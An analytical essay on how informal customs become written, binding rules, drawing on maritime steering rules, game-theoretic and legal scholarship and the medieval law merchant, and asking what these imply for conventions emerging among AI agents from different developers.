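# Turning custom into binding rules: the historical record and what it implies for AI agents

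## Custom, convention and binding rule: the terms and the question

When steamships came into use on British rivers in the early nineteenth century, they kept to the port (left) side of the channel in the Mersey and to the starboard (right) side in the Thames. Kemp (2007), in *The Colregs and the Princess Alice*, describes both as local rules. In 1840 Trinity House, the corporation in charge of English lighthouses and pilotage, wrote a single rule for the whole country, which was to keep to starboard, and Parliament made it law in 1846.

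Writers on law often tell a story in which people who deal with one another settle into a regular practice, somebody writes it down, and an authority then holds everyone to it, including newcomers. They tell it about merchants, seamen and broadcasters, and historians dispute the best-known version. Companies now use software agents that deal with other companies' agents, and these agents may also settle into regular practices. The dispute matters in practice because anyone who wants to write those practices down and make them binding relies on some idea of how custom became binding in the past.

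Even the river history is more complicated than it looks. *The rules of the road* (Irish Waterways History, 2019) reproduces a report by commissioners who inquired into pilotage in 1836. They found no defined rules for preventing steamer collisions, although they knew of rules in force on the Clyde. In a thesis on the early regulations, Bahr (1998) found local rules that contradicted each other, and concluded that the steering rules Trinity House took over from the Admiralty contradicted well-established practice. If Bahr is right, the drafters overrode the practice of at least some captains.

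### The terms

A **convention** is a regularity that people or agents follow because they expect the others to follow it, where another regularity would have served as well or nearly so. David Hume's example was two men in a rowing boat who fall into a common stroke without any promise. The philosopher David Lewis gave the idea its modern form in his book *Convention* (1969), and *Convention for One* (2026) still treats his account as arguably the received view. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, a regularity R is a convention in a population facing some recurrent situation if five things hold, and if everyone knows that they hold, knows that everyone knows it, and so on upwards:

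1. all members of the population follow R;
2. each of them expects the rest to follow it too;
3. their preferences among the possible combinations of actions are roughly alike;
4. everyone prefers general conformity to R, provided that at least all but one conform;
5. some incompatible regularity R′ exists, and everyone would prefer general conformity to that one if at least all but one followed it.

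The fifth condition makes conventions arbitrary by requiring a possible alternative, R′. Driving on the right meets this condition because everyone could drive on the left instead. Breathing is not a convention, even though everybody does it, because it has no such alternative. Lewis relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions. A convention in his sense is also an equilibrium, meaning that no participant gains by departing from it alone.

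A **custom** is a settled practice that its followers regard as obligatory, so that they criticise or punish departures. Parisi (2000), in *The Formation of Customary Law*, gives the legal definition as a general practice plus a belief that the practice is obligatory, known as *opinio iuris*. Greeting neighbours cordially is a common practice, but it lacks that belief, and no court would enforce it. Parisi concedes a long-standing flaw in the legal definition, which is that it is hard to see how a practice could create law if people must already believe that the law requires it. The related notion of **trade usage** avoids some of this difficulty. A trade usage is a practice so regularly observed in a trade that a court may read it into a contract.

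Philosophers disagree about how far convention and custom differ. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become customs. He argued that once a convention prevails, a person who departs from it acts against everyone's preferences, including his own, and others will reproach or distrust him for it. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency, and that rational agents could keep up a Lewisian convention without regarding it as a norm or punishing anyone. Gilbert's point is the reason to keep the two terms separate, because evidence that everybody does something is not evidence that anybody thinks they have to do it.

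**Codification** means writing a rule into an authoritative text, whether or not the drafter keeps the content of the earlier practice. A **binding rule** applies even to those who did not follow it before, and breaking it has a consequence. Rules can be codified without becoming statute, as the steamers' rules were between 1840 and 1846. In February 1841 Viscount Sandon asked in the House of Commons whether the government would legislate. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, records that Henry Labouchere, President of the Board of Trade, replied that the steam trade had generally adopted the Trinity House rules and that the best judges advised against giving them "the validity of an enactment". He expected the courts to punish careless breaches anyway.

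Labouchere also believed, apparently wrongly, that the rule for carriages on the high road rested on custom alone. Tes' *Historic Blunders* (2004), a short magazine piece, dates the legal duty to keep left on British highways to 1835. If that date is right, the responsible minister mistook a six-year-old law for a custom, which is some reason to be cautious about confident statements that "this was always the practice".

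### Three payoff structures

Whether a written rule works by itself depends on what the people under it stand to gain. Suppose two steamers approach each other in a narrow channel. Each captain picks a side, and the pair of numbers gives captain A's payoff, then captain B's.

| | B keeps to port | B keeps to starboard |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to port** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps to starboard** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

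This is a pure coordination problem. It has two good outcomes, the captains do not care which they reach, and the only difficulty is guessing alike. A written rule can remove that difficulty, because once each captain has read it and supposes that the other has too, following it is the safe thing to do. *Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000) makes the general claim that a legal rule can guide behaviour by giving people a point around which to coordinate. According to *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, this effect needs neither sanctions nor any belief that the lawgiver is legitimate. Young (2015) observes in *The Evolution of Social Norms* that punishing deviants is unnecessary here because failing to coordinate already leaves them worse off.

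A text coordinates people only if they expect each other to act on it. *Compliance on the Cheap*, a review in the New Rambler Review, points out that much the same stop and yield signs exist around the world but work very unevenly. In the reviewer's hometown in India, most drivers treat them as suggestions.

Now let captain A come from the Mersey and captain B from the Thames, each with habits that would be a nuisance to unlearn.

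| | B keeps to port | B keeps to starboard |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to port** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps to starboard** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both still want to match, but they prefer different conventions, so any single rule leaves one of them with the smaller payoff. If neither can signal to the other, the game has an equilibrium in which each favours his own habit, so A keeps to port with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. They then match only four times in nine, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3, which is less than the 1 that a captain gets by giving in completely. If instead both could see the same coin toss and follow it, each would expect 3/2.

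A written rule settles the matter as the coin did, except that the toss happens only once and the same side loses on every later voyage. The loser is still better off than in the guessing game, but he is likely to compare his position with the one he had on his own river, where his habit prevailed and his payoff was 2. He may comply anyway. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, found that players with conflicting interests tended to choose whichever equilibrium a message had singled out, even when an openly random device picked the message. Parisi adds that the conflict softens where people change roles, since a trader who buys today and sells tomorrow has little reason to hold out for a rule that favours buyers.

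The remaining structure is the prisoner's dilemma. The economist Robert Sugden illustrates it with two academics who swap houses for their sabbaticals. Each can look after the other's house or leave it a mess.

| | B takes care | B leaves a mess |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A leaves a mess** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each gains 1 by being careless, whatever the other does, so both end with 1 when they could have had 2. (The Stanford Encyclopedia's table has 0, 0 in the last cell, which makes carelessness towards a careless partner no better than care. With 1, 1, carelessness is better in both cases.) Writing "take care of the house" in a code doesn't change these payoffs. Care becomes the better choice only if carelessness brings a penalty greater than 1.

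Repeated dealings can keep people honest without a court. Suppose the academics swap repeatedly, and each responds to a single mess by never taking care again. A cheat then gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later swap. If each swap leads to another with probability *p*, the expected number of later swaps is *p*/(1 − *p*), which reaches 1 when *p* is one half. If *p* is higher than that, a cheat expects to lose more than he gains, so no outside help is needed. Otherwise, and especially among strangers who will not meet again, a third party has to punish cheats. Lewis's definition of convention excludes such cases. Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, reserve the term "social norm" for regularities in these mixed-motive games, and what holds people to them looks much more like custom than convention.

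A rule can move from one category to another as conditions change. Keeping to starboard in a river is almost purely a coordination problem until the tide runs. Kemp notes that a ship heading against the tide would try to stay out of the main stream. Her captain then gains by using the slack water on whichever side it lies, so the written rule that was enough for him at high water may need a penalty to enforce it an hour later.

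### Restatement, selection, replacement

A drafter can do three things to an existing practice. **Restatement** is writing down the one existing custom. For example, the commissioners of 1836 recorded that when two sailing vessels meet on contrary tacks, the one on the port tack gives way, which the courts already accepted. **Selection** is choosing one of several rival customs. Canadian provinces drove on different sides of the road until a move towards the right began in the 1920s, as Marginal Revolution's *Switching conventions* (2004) recounts. **Replacement** is putting a new rule in place of the existing practice. Newfoundland, not yet part of Canada, drove on the left until 1947 and then changed to the right.

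Whether a rule restates, selects or replaces custom depends on whose practice one looks at. Kemp describes Trinity House as selecting the Thames rule over the Mersey rule. A Liverpool captain who had never left the Mersey would have called it replacement, and on Bahr's account, so would other captains. The three also have different payoffs. Restating a custom requires nobody to change, so it meets little opposition. Selection favors one group's custom over another's, and replacement requires everyone to relearn, whatever they gain later.

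### AI agents and habits that nobody designed

An **AI agent** is a software system built on an AI model that takes actions over many steps for a user or company, including dealings with other agents. One such agent might be negotiating a freight booking by message with a carrier's agent, built by a different developer, when the connection drops. If both agents try to reopen it, they block each other, and if both wait, it stays closed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem between two people whose phone call is cut off. Each would prefer that the other call back, because the caller pays, but would rather call than not talk. This is the same problem as in the captains' second table, except that here the two must do different things.

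In Young's models, which are about people, a norm can settle without anyone designing it. The participants know only their own experience and a sample of other people's, mostly choose what does best against that experience, and occasionally do something odd. None of this obviously requires a human. An agent can adjust to its counterpart during an exchange and may keep notes for the next one, and a developer who sees that waiting gets the job done will probably keep that behavior in the next version. Developers also train their models on overlapping text, so agents from rival companies may start out seeing the same option as the obvious one.

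Shared training can give agents common habits that are easily mistaken for conventions. If two agents write dates the same way only because both learned it from the same text, neither does it because the other does, so the habit is not a convention. The practical test is to change what the other agents do and see whether a given agent changes too. This does not require settling what the agent "knows". The philosopher Tyler Burge objected to Lewis that an isolated people who believe theirs is the only possible language still speak it by convention. Software could likewise follow a convention without knowing that alternatives exist.

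It also matters that the agents come from different developers. *Convention for One* argues that a single person can have conventions with her later self, like the woman who tips over her pill bottle at night to signal that she has taken the pill. Such conventions are usually easy to change, because only one person has to change her mind. A habit shared by copies of one company's model is in much the same position, because the company can retrain the model. When the habit spans several companies, no single company can change it alone, which is the same problem that arose with rivers and roads.

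### Six questions for every case

The cases come from different centuries and trades, so they are comparable only if each faces the same questions.

1. **Was there a prior practice?** The evidence has to come from somewhere other than the code and its promoters.
2. **How many rivals did it have?** New South Wales and Victoria each had a workable railway gauge. The trouble, as Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, describes it, fell on trains between Sydney and Melbourne, all of which needed a mechanical switch.
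3. **Who wrote the rule?** Where the parties prefer different conventions, a drafter who is also a party can choose his own.
4. **Did the text keep the practice?** The answer may be restatement for one group and replacement for its neighbours.
5. **What enforced it?** Sometimes the collision is penalty enough. The rules annexed to the 1836 report went further, with a fine of up to five pounds, half of it payable to the informer.
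6. **What happened afterwards?** People may ignore a rule, or go on obeying it long after its reason has gone. The American social security system originally encouraged retirement at 65. In the early 1960s Congress changed the law so that retiring anywhere between 62 and 65 brought essentially the same expected benefits, and yet, Young reports, retirements went on bunching at 65 until well into the 1990s.

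## What theory says about when a written rule improves on a custom

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the best-known account of what a society with only custom lacks. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he imagined a community with rules about violence, theft and promises, but without a legislature, courts or officials. Hart thought people could live well under such rules only in a small, close community whose surroundings hardly changed. Anywhere else he expected three defects, and he proposed a kind of rule to cure each one.

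| Defect | What goes wrong | Cure |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | People disagree about what the rule is, and have no text or official to settle it | A rule of recognition, which tells them where to look for the valid rules |
| Slow change | Habits drift, but nobody can decide to drop an old rule or adopt a new one | A rule of change, which empowers some person or body to make and repeal rules |
| Inefficient enforcement | Quarrels over whether someone broke a rule drag on, and victims and their friends do the punishing | A rule of adjudication, which names who decides and how |

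Hart thought the crucial step towards certainty came when people accepted a text as the authority on what the rule is, not when they wrote the custom down. A harbour could have three printed guides to local practice and be no better off if each captain quoted whichever guide suited him.

The remedies for a custom's defects can also come at different times. Steamer captains, for example, could consult Trinity House's written rules for six years before those rules became statute.

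Economists have restated Hart's complaints in terms of cost. Parisi, in *Sources of Law and the Institutional Design of Lawmaking*, observes that a custom costs almost nothing to create, because it arises from dealings people have for other reasons. The costs come later, when a court has to find out what the practice was and what people believed about it. Custom also needs very wide participation, which gives minorities some protection but makes it slow to form and change.

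Custom's slowness to change is not always a fault. In his paper on the formation of customary law, Parisi notes that once a community has settled on an inferior custom, the losses from switching to a better one may exceed the gains. A lawmaker can therefore learn from Hart what institutions add to custom, but not when the addition is worthwhile.

### Hayek's impasse and the number of traders

The economist Friedrich Hayek, a leading defender of rules that nobody designed, conceded in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* that people cannot do without legislation altogether, because law that grows spontaneously can reach a dead end it cannot escape unaided, or can be too slow to correct itself. He did not explain what such a dead end was, what caused it or how often to expect one. In *From custom to law, an economic rationale behind the black lettering*, Rossi and Spagano (2018) try to fill this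 gap with an explanation based on the number of people under the rule.

Rossi and Spagano argue that a larger population causes two problems for custom. First, several customs are more likely to develop for the same business, and none of them is as likely to win. People who follow different customs lose something to the mismatch whenever they deal with each other, and the losses continue as long as the rival customs do. Rossi and Spagano take this to be Hayek's case of a process that cannot free itself. Second, even a single custom takes longer to spread through a large population, because each newcomer must see, learn and copy it. This is especially slow where there are several languages or poor communications. They take this to be the case in which correction comes too slowly.

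An authority can remove mismatches and delays by picking one custom and publishing it as a rule to everybody at once. Rossi and Spagano admit that not everybody actually learns of the rule, but pretending that they do lets a court hold people to a rule they never read. They count town criers and binding precedents as publication too. Intervention can be worthwhile when choosing and enforcing a single rule is less of a burden than the mismatches and delays it removes. They don't say how large a population must be for this to happen, because it depends on language, communications and how alike the people are.

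An example with invented figures, not taken from Rossi and Spagano, shows the arithmetic. Suppose that 60% of 1,000 traders follow one custom and 40% follow another. Each trader has 10 meetings a year with partners drawn at random, which makes 5,000 meetings in total, since each involves two traders. The chance that the two follow different customs is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%, so 2,400 meetings a year go wrong. At $5 a mismatch, the traders lose $12,000 a year. If choosing and publishing one rule costs $10,000, and each of the 400 minority traders pays $20 to switch, the total cost is $18,000, which the savings would cover in a year and a half.

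With only 100 traders, the yearly loss falls to $1,200. The cost of the rule falls much less, to $10,800, because drafting costs the same regardless of how many people read the rule. The rule then takes nine years to recover its cost.

Population matters in this example only because more traders share the fixed cost of drafting. The total cost of switching and the loss from mismatches both grow in proportion to the number of traders, so even in an enormous market it would take at least eight months for the rule to recover its costs. If the cost of drafting also grew in proportion, because there were more languages, ports and interests to consult, population would make no difference.

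The 400 minority traders bear the whole cost of switching. They also lose more from the confusion between customs, because each has six meetings a year that go wrong, against four for a majority trader. If the two sides split the $5, a minority trader saves $15 a year under the new rule and recovers his $20 in 16 months, while a majority trader saves $10 a year and changes nothing. A minority trader who plans to retire next year loses money. Either custom could be justified this way. Imposing the minority's custom on the other 600 would cost $22,000 and repay in under two years, so a drafter from the minority could truthfully say that his own custom was worth imposing.

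If the traders met at random, they might have settled on one custom without a written rule. A minority trader who switches alone cuts his bad meetings from six to four and saves $5 a year, so he recovers the $20 cost of switching in four years. Each switch also makes switching more attractive to the next trader. The traders would stay divided only if something stopped this process, such as an even split, a very expensive switch, or a minority whose members deal mostly with one another.

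That last possibility is a problem for Rossi and Spagano. Suppose that only 240 of the 5,000 meetings are between traders from different groups. No minority trader would switch alone, since nearly all his partners keep the old custom, so the impasse would last. But it costs only $1,200 a year, and the same code would take 15 years to pay for itself. Local captains from the Mersey and the Thames presumably seldom met, which allowed their different habits to last but also limited the harm.

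The case for a written code is therefore strongest when two groups have recently begun to mix, even if the total number of people hasn't grown. Rossi and Spagano's historical evidence comes from merchants in sixteenth-century Bruges, Antwerp and London. Much of it concerns foreigners arriving with different customs, so it fits an explanation based on mixing at least as well as one based on group size.

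Their argument, as stated, is also hard to refute. They propose that publishing a code is a sign that the population had already passed its threshold, which would make every published code confirm the theory. They add that a government may leave a worthwhile rule unwritten if those in power see no benefit to themselves, so a missing code does not count against the theory either. Their example from international law has a similar weakness. They attribute the survival of custom there partly to the small number of states, but states also have no superior who could impose a code, and a single case cannot separate the two causes.

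### What custom can discover and what a drafter can announce

Rossi and Spagano compare a custom with a written rule of the same content. In *Customary rules versus designed rules*, a University of Hamburg working paper, Zdybel asks whether custom and design tend to produce different rules. He starts from the premise that people do not know what others want from a rule and have to find out.

In one reading of his model, two merchants buy from the same dealers. When a dealer cheats one of them, the victim gets redress only if both merchants confront the dealer, at a cost *c* to each. Redress is worth *g* to the victim only if he minds that kind of cheating, and *g* is more than 2*c*. There are *N* kinds of cheating, such as short weight, poor quality or the wrong grain size, and neither merchant knows which kinds the other minds. The kind of cheating and the victim are random in each period.

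Under custom, two merchants learn by trying which kinds of cheating the other will help against. The first time a dealer gives one of them short weight, the other must decide whether to help in the hope that the first will return the favour. If he helps, he reveals that he minds short weight too. After a few rounds, they reveal nothing more. From then on, they help each other in the kinds of cases where help has worked and permanently ignore the rest, including any kind where one let the other down. Zdybel likens this to what game theorists call a finitely revealing equilibrium, in which players disclose private information in a limited number of steps.

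Helping for the first time makes sense only if the helper puts the chance of lasting reciprocity, *p*, high enough:

*p* > ((1 − δ) / δ) × 2*Nc* / (*g* − 2*c*)

Here δ is what a dollar next period is worth today, and *N* is the number of kinds of cheating. *N* matters most because, as it grows, each kind recurs less often and the helper waits longer for a return on his effort. With illustrative figures of *c* = 1, *g* = 6 and δ = 0.95, *p* must exceed 11% if there are 4 kinds of cheating and 53% if there are 20. With 40 kinds, even *p* = 100% would not be enough. A merchant whose partner does not yet expect cooperation can start by helping unasked, but he risks paying twice for nothing, so the required chance rises to 18% with 4 kinds and 62% with 20.

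Zdybel expects custom to stay simple because people can apply a rule only if they know the facts it depends on. His best example is from Shasta County in California, where ranchers and farmers held that the owner of straying cattle pays for the damage. Anyone who knows whose cattle they are can apply that rule. A rule that excused careful owners would have required neighbours to learn about each other's fences.

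A designed rule works like the coin toss that both captains could see, a simple case of what game theorists call a correlated equilibrium. A third party publishes a list of the kinds of cheating that both merchants must confront. Each merchant then has to judge only whether the list as a whole suits him well enough and whether the other is likely to follow it. If the list covers half of all kinds, and the other figures stay the same, a merchant who is sure his partner will follow it will do so too as long as he objects to at least 37% of the items on it. If he thinks there is only a 50% chance that his partner will follow it, he needs to object to about 40%. The condition no longer depends on *N*, so a list of 400 items is no harder to sustain than a list of 4.

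Legislation can improve on custom by making rules more complex. Zdybel gives the example of blood money, which a killer's side paid to the victim's kin in much of medieval Europe. The amount typically depended only on the victim's status, but after royal legislation in Scotland the rules drew finer distinctions. One text required a rider to pay far more for riding forward over a pedestrian than for backing his horse into one, because the pedestrian should have watched out for a backing horse.

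Zdybel thinks designed rules are open to error and capture because of the same 37% figure. A merchant would go on following a list even if more than 60% of what it demanded brought him nothing. He cannot refuse only the useless items, because in the model a single refusal ends his partner's confidence in the whole list. The list can therefore contain the drafter's mistakes, or clauses that suit his friends, and still be followed. Custom leaves no such room, because a merchant who dislikes an emerging practice can withhold help while it is forming. Similarly, under a disputed doctrine of international law, a state that persistently objects to a custom as it forms can stay outside it.

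This protection can also block changes in which the winners would gain more than the losers lose. Economists call these Kaldor-Hicks improvements, whether or not anybody compensates the losers. The single trading rule is one such change, and the trader about to retire would lose from it. Under Zdybel's version of custom, he could block it for as long as people needed his cooperation, but a legislator could adopt it without his agreement.

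When only two merchants are involved, each can veto a custom. In larger groups, Parisi holds that no single individual can prevent a general custom from emerging, which seems right for a market of 1,000 traders. He also describes how people with poor information copy those who acted before them, so a biased or mistaken first mover can start a cascade in which later arrivals ignore their own doubts. Parisi concludes that leaders with a stake in the outcome could manipulate custom too.

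Zdybel himself describes a version with three agents, where one can contribute half of the total effort and the others a quarter each. Cooperation requires more than half, so the strong agent can work with either of the others, but they can achieve nothing without him. Zdybel expects the custom to favour the strong agent. He also grants that a custom can harm people who had no part in making it, such as the neighbours of landowners who agree among themselves where to dump waste. The claim is therefore limited to custom being hard to capture against the wishes of people whose cooperation it needs, which does not protect the weak or those left out of making it.

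The claim about complexity rests on two simplifications that Zdybel acknowledges. He leaves out the effort of making and learning detailed rules. If the merchants cannot keep 400 items in their heads, neither can rely on the other to know them, and the coordination fails. He also treats every kind of cheating as a separate experiment, so a merchant who gets help over short weight learns nothing about his partner's views on poor quality. People do reason from one case to similar ones, so custom could become more detailed than the formula allows.

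Zdybel's all-or-nothing view of codes also looks doubtful. Many drivers exceed the speed limit but still keep to their side of the road, and the rest of the highway code remains in force. If users can drop a bad clause and keep the rest, a captured code is less secure than he supposes.

### Writing the rule before anyone knows his role

Fon and Parisi, in *Customary Law and Articulation Theories*, give a reason to write the rule before the practice develops, reversing the usual order. In their example, a rescuer who makes an effort *e* loses *ae*², and the person in trouble gains *be*. Their combined gain is largest when *e* = *b*/(2*a*).

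If a custom of rescue has to grow out of practice, someone must bear the burden of the first rescue, hoping that others will rescue him if he is in trouble later. Because he discounts that future benefit, he makes less than the ideal effort. He makes 91% of the ideal effort if the discount rate is 5%, he is equally likely to be the rescuer or the one in trouble in every later period, and he assumes others will later match his effort.

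The shortfall grows with the number of people, because a rescuer drawn from a crowd will rarely need rescue himself. At the same discount rate, his effort is 67% of the ideal in a group of 10 and 17% in a group of 100. (Fon and Parisi's own formula gives lower figures. It multiplies future payoffs by 1/*N*, although a person who is rescuer with probability 1/*N* and rescued with probability 1/*N* takes part 2/*N* of the time. The figures here use 2/*N*, which agrees with their two-person case.)

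A delay before a custom becomes binding does similar damage. Under German doctrine, an international custom has generally needed thirty years of practice to be recognised, and under French jurisprudence forty. If the two-person custom starts to bind only after thirty years, the first rescuer's effort drops from 91% of the ideal to about 71%.

Fon and Parisi use the term "articulation" for parties stating a rule before anyone is in trouble. Nobody has to carry out a rescue at that point, so each person weighs only the effort of future rescues against their benefits. If each person is equally likely to be the rescuer or the rescued, everyone endorses exactly the ideal effort, whatever the discount rate, the size of the group or the delay. Large groups and long delays still make people less willing to take part in articulation, but they no longer distort the effort people endorse.

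This result depends on people expecting to be rescued as often as they rescue others. Someone who expects to be the rescued party 60% of the time would endorse 1.5 times the ideal effort, and someone who expects it 25% of the time would endorse a third of the ideal. Articulating the rule also doesn't remove the effect of distrust: if people think there is a 50% chance that others will reciprocate, the effort they endorse falls by half.

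Fon and Parisi also assume the hardest part, that people who endorse a rule then keep to it. Endorsing a rule requires no sacrifice, but a sailor who later sees someone else's boat sinking gives up as much to rescue it as he would have without the rule. They show that people choose better rules in advance, but whether people obey those rules depends on the penalty or on the value of future dealings.

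Fon and Parisi's advice also conflicts with Zdybel's. They want the rule settled early, while nobody knows which side they will be on. In Zdybel's account, people learn what they want from a rule through practice, so a drafter who writes too early has to guess. Waiting is therefore likely to make the rule better informed but less fair. When to write it depends on whether fairness or information is scarcer in the trade concerned. Where people change sides often, as Parisi's merchants did between buying and selling, waiting makes the rule only slightly less fair.

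### A public list without a police force

Hart's third cure tends to combine two jobs, deciding what counts as a breach and punishing it. Hadfield and Weingast (2012), in *What is Law?*, separate them. In their model, a public body can only classify conduct as wrongful or not, and ordinary people punish wrongdoers by refusing to deal with them.

In a draft of the article, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) model one seller and two buyers. The seller sometimes has a chance to cheat one buyer and save the cost of proper delivery. Suppose each buyer pays $100, proper delivery to each costs $55, and a dollar next period is worth 90 cents today. Cheating then gains the seller $55. If only the victim boycotts him for a period, he loses 90% of a $45 profit, or $40.50, so cheating pays. If both buyers boycott him, he loses $81, so cheating doesn't pay. At this price, a joint boycott is both necessary and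 sufficient to deter cheating whenever proper delivery costs between about $47 and $64.

Two buyers can boycott a seller together only if they agree on what deserves a boycott. Each has her own view of what the seller promised, which the other cannot reproduce, so a buyer who acted on her own judgment could not count on the other to join her. A published classification of what deserves a boycott gives both the same answer. Hadfield and Weingast argue that even a buyer who received what she paid for has a reason to give up a purchase on the other's behalf. If she doesn't, the other buyer will infer that she no longer finds the arrangement worth supporting and will stop supporting it too, and she will lose her own protection against the seller.

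From this, Hadfield and Weingast derive several features that philosophers associate with the rule of law. The classification has to be stable, or buyers could not infer from a boycott today who will join one tomorrow. It has to be general and impersonal, so that each buyer can expect to benefit from it. It also has to be open to new arguments, so that buyers can get new kinds of wrong recognised as their needs change. They offer a proof that order of this kind is possible, not that these features guarantee it. They leave open how a body that issues such a classification comes into existence and how buyers choose between two such bodies. The choice matters because rival classifications would bring back the uncertainty that a single one is supposed to remove.

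The proof requires every buyer to join the boycott. With two buyers, each knows that the boycott fails without her, and each sees at once if the other doesn't join. In a market of 1,000 buyers, one buyer's failure to join changes nothing, and probably nobody notices it. The model also assumes that everyone observes how the seller performed, which is a strong assumption where goods travel in closed crates.

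Parisi suggests letting custom supply the rules and having a central authority enforce them. Punishment deters wrongdoers for everybody's benefit, but the punisher alone bears the burden, so private people will punish too little. He thinks this is why ancient customs mostly dealt with wrongs that had an identifiable victim, whose family had a reason to act. Hadfield and Weingast instead put the central authority in charge of the rules and leave enforcement to the people who use them. Their arrangement suits small groups whose members can see what others do. Parisi's suits large groups if a court can find out what the custom is at a tolerable cost, though he warns that this can be expensive.

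### What the historical cases could refute

Evidence in the records could undermine each of these arguments. If Rossi and Spagano are right, a written code should follow a rise in the number of users, or at least a new mixing of groups, and complaints about conflicting rules should appear before the code does. A code drawn up for a small group that already agreed would count against their argument, as would a busy trade in which strangers with rival customs dealt with each other for generations without visible problems.

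A long-lived unwritten custom full of exceptions would be evidence against Zdybel's account of complexity. So would a series of codes simpler than the practice before them, unless the drafters were trying to reduce the effort of learning the rules, which he leaves out. He also implies that clauses favoring one side should mostly enter when somebody drafts a text. If the unwritten custom already favored the stronger party, bargaining power or Parisi's biased first movers explain more than drafting does.

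If Fon and Parisi are right, people who regularly switch roles should agree on more even-handed rules than people who do not. A captain sometimes gives way and sometimes has the right of way, but a shipowner seldom becomes a merchant with cargo to ship. Collision rules should therefore favor one side less than cargo rules do. If both are equally one-sided, switching roles matters less than Fon and Parisi suppose.

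Evidence against Hadfield and Weingast would come from a trade that had a clear published list of rules, visible breaches and customers free to go elsewhere, but where traders kept breaking the rules openly until the state began to fine them. Failure in other settings would prove little. For example, a radio station cannot boycott a rival's signal, and two ships that meet once in fog have no future business to withhold. Laboratory experiments can answer the narrower question of whether an announcement alone changes behaviour more cleanly than archives can.

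The argument from numbers is hard to test with archives because trade and the reach of governments have often grown together. A code that appears as a port gets busier fits Rossi and Spagano's account, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that rulers write codes as soon as they can enforce them. Dated complaints can help separate the two. If traders were protesting about mismatched customs years before any ruler took an interest, the pressure came from trade. But when the code's own preamble is the first record of confusion, the only evidence comes from someone who wanted the code.

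## Merchant custom: the archives and the modern trade codes

The best-known story of custom turning into law is about medieval merchants. Leon Trakman, a legal scholar, and Bruce Benson, an economist, told it at length in the 1980s and 1990s. Traders who travelled between the ports and fairs of Europe had no common ruler, so they worked out commercial rules by trial and error, and the best of these spread until merchants everywhere followed them. Courts staffed by merchants settled disputes under the same rules. States later absorbed these customs, known as the law merchant or *lex mercatoria*, into national law. In England, Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century judge, usually gets the credit for this.

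Supporters of private ordering (rules that groups make and enforce without the state) often cite the story as proof that it works. Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, breaks the story into three claims: merchant law was universal, was independent of other legal systems, and rested on largely unwritten custom. Dyble judges that archival research has so far produced virtually no evidence of universal customary law. Merchants might still have kept one another honest without a sovereign, and economists have a model of how they could have done it.

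### A judge with a record book

Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast published the model in 1990, in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*. Their merchants face a prisoner's dilemma with a new partner each time, so a victim never gets the chance to pay a cheat back. A private judge, whom they call the law merchant, cannot seize goods or imprison anybody. He can only award damages and remember who failed to pay them. Each round of trade goes as follows:

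1. Before dealing, each merchant may pay the judge a fee to learn whether his partner has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two trade, and each is honest or cheats.
3. A victim may complain, at his own expense, but only if he made the inquiry first.
4. The judge awards damages against the cheat, who pays or refuses.
5. The judge keeps a permanent record of refusals, and nobody deals honestly with a merchant who has one.

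Let *v* be the value of an honest deal to each side, *g* the extra gain from cheating, *q* the inquiry fee, *c* the expense of complaining and δ what a dollar next period is worth today. If damages cost the cheat exactly what the victim receives, an award *J* keeps everybody honest when it is at least as large as both *g* and *c*, and when

*J* ≤ δ(*v* − *q*) / (1 − δ)

The right-hand side is the value of staying in business. With illustrative figures of *v* = $100, *g* = $50, *q* = $10, *c* = $20 and δ = 0.9, a merchant with a clean record expects future trade worth $810. Any award between $50 and $810 works, because a smaller one would not deter cheating and a cheat would leave the trade rather than pay a larger one. The scheme fails only if merchants are so impatient, or so likely to quit, that a dollar next period is worth less than about 36 cents today.

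Hadfield and Weingast's later boycott model depends on every buyer having a reason to join in. In Milgrom, North and Weingast's model, the procedure itself provides the incentives. Damages reward the victim for complaining, which puts the cheat's name on record if he doesn't pay. The inquiry rule gives every merchant a reason to check the record, because a merchant who skips the inquiry cannot complain, so his partner can cheat him safely. The judge might demand bribes for a clean record, but in the model the prospect of losing future fees can restrain him.

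The model is set at the fairs of Champagne, the great meeting place of European trade in the thirteenth century. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie replied in 2012 that the courts at those fairs were public, run by officials of the local rulers. If they are right, the model describes Champagne poorly, but it still shows that strangers can trade honestly without a police force if somebody keeps a reliable list of those who owe damages and people who want protection have to consult it.

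That result gives little support to the rest of the story, however, because the model assumes that the judge recognises cheating. The result is the same whether he gets his idea of cheating from a universal custom, a city statute or the words of the contract.

### Kadens on contract, statute and brokers

Emily Kadens, a legal historian at Northwestern University, has made the fullest case against the customary law merchant. She argues that most of the rules that were widespread came from contract and statute. A contract form could spread from port to port because anybody could copy it. A clause binds whoever signs it, even if nobody thinks the practice is obligatory without it, so finding the same clause in ten cities is not evidence that the practice was customary there.

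Kadens argues that custom, by comparison, usually could not move to a new place and stay the same, because it depended on what the people of one place knew and did. Dyble notes that communities also tended to define their customs after the event and in local terms. For example, historians have found local differences in how merchants shared losses at sea and in how many days of grace a debtor had to pay a bill of exchange after it fell due.

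Such differences would have made long-distance trade difficult if each merchant had needed to learn the rules of every town. Kadens argues that merchants instead hired people who already knew them. A Florentine selling cloth abroad could use a local broker, who found the buyer and knew how business was done in the town. Brokers therefore weaken the economic case for uniformity. In the earlier example of 1,000 traders, if brokers had prevented each $5 mismatch by charging $1, the written rule would have saved only $2,400 a year. Recovering its $18,000 cost would have taken seven and a half years instead of one and a half.

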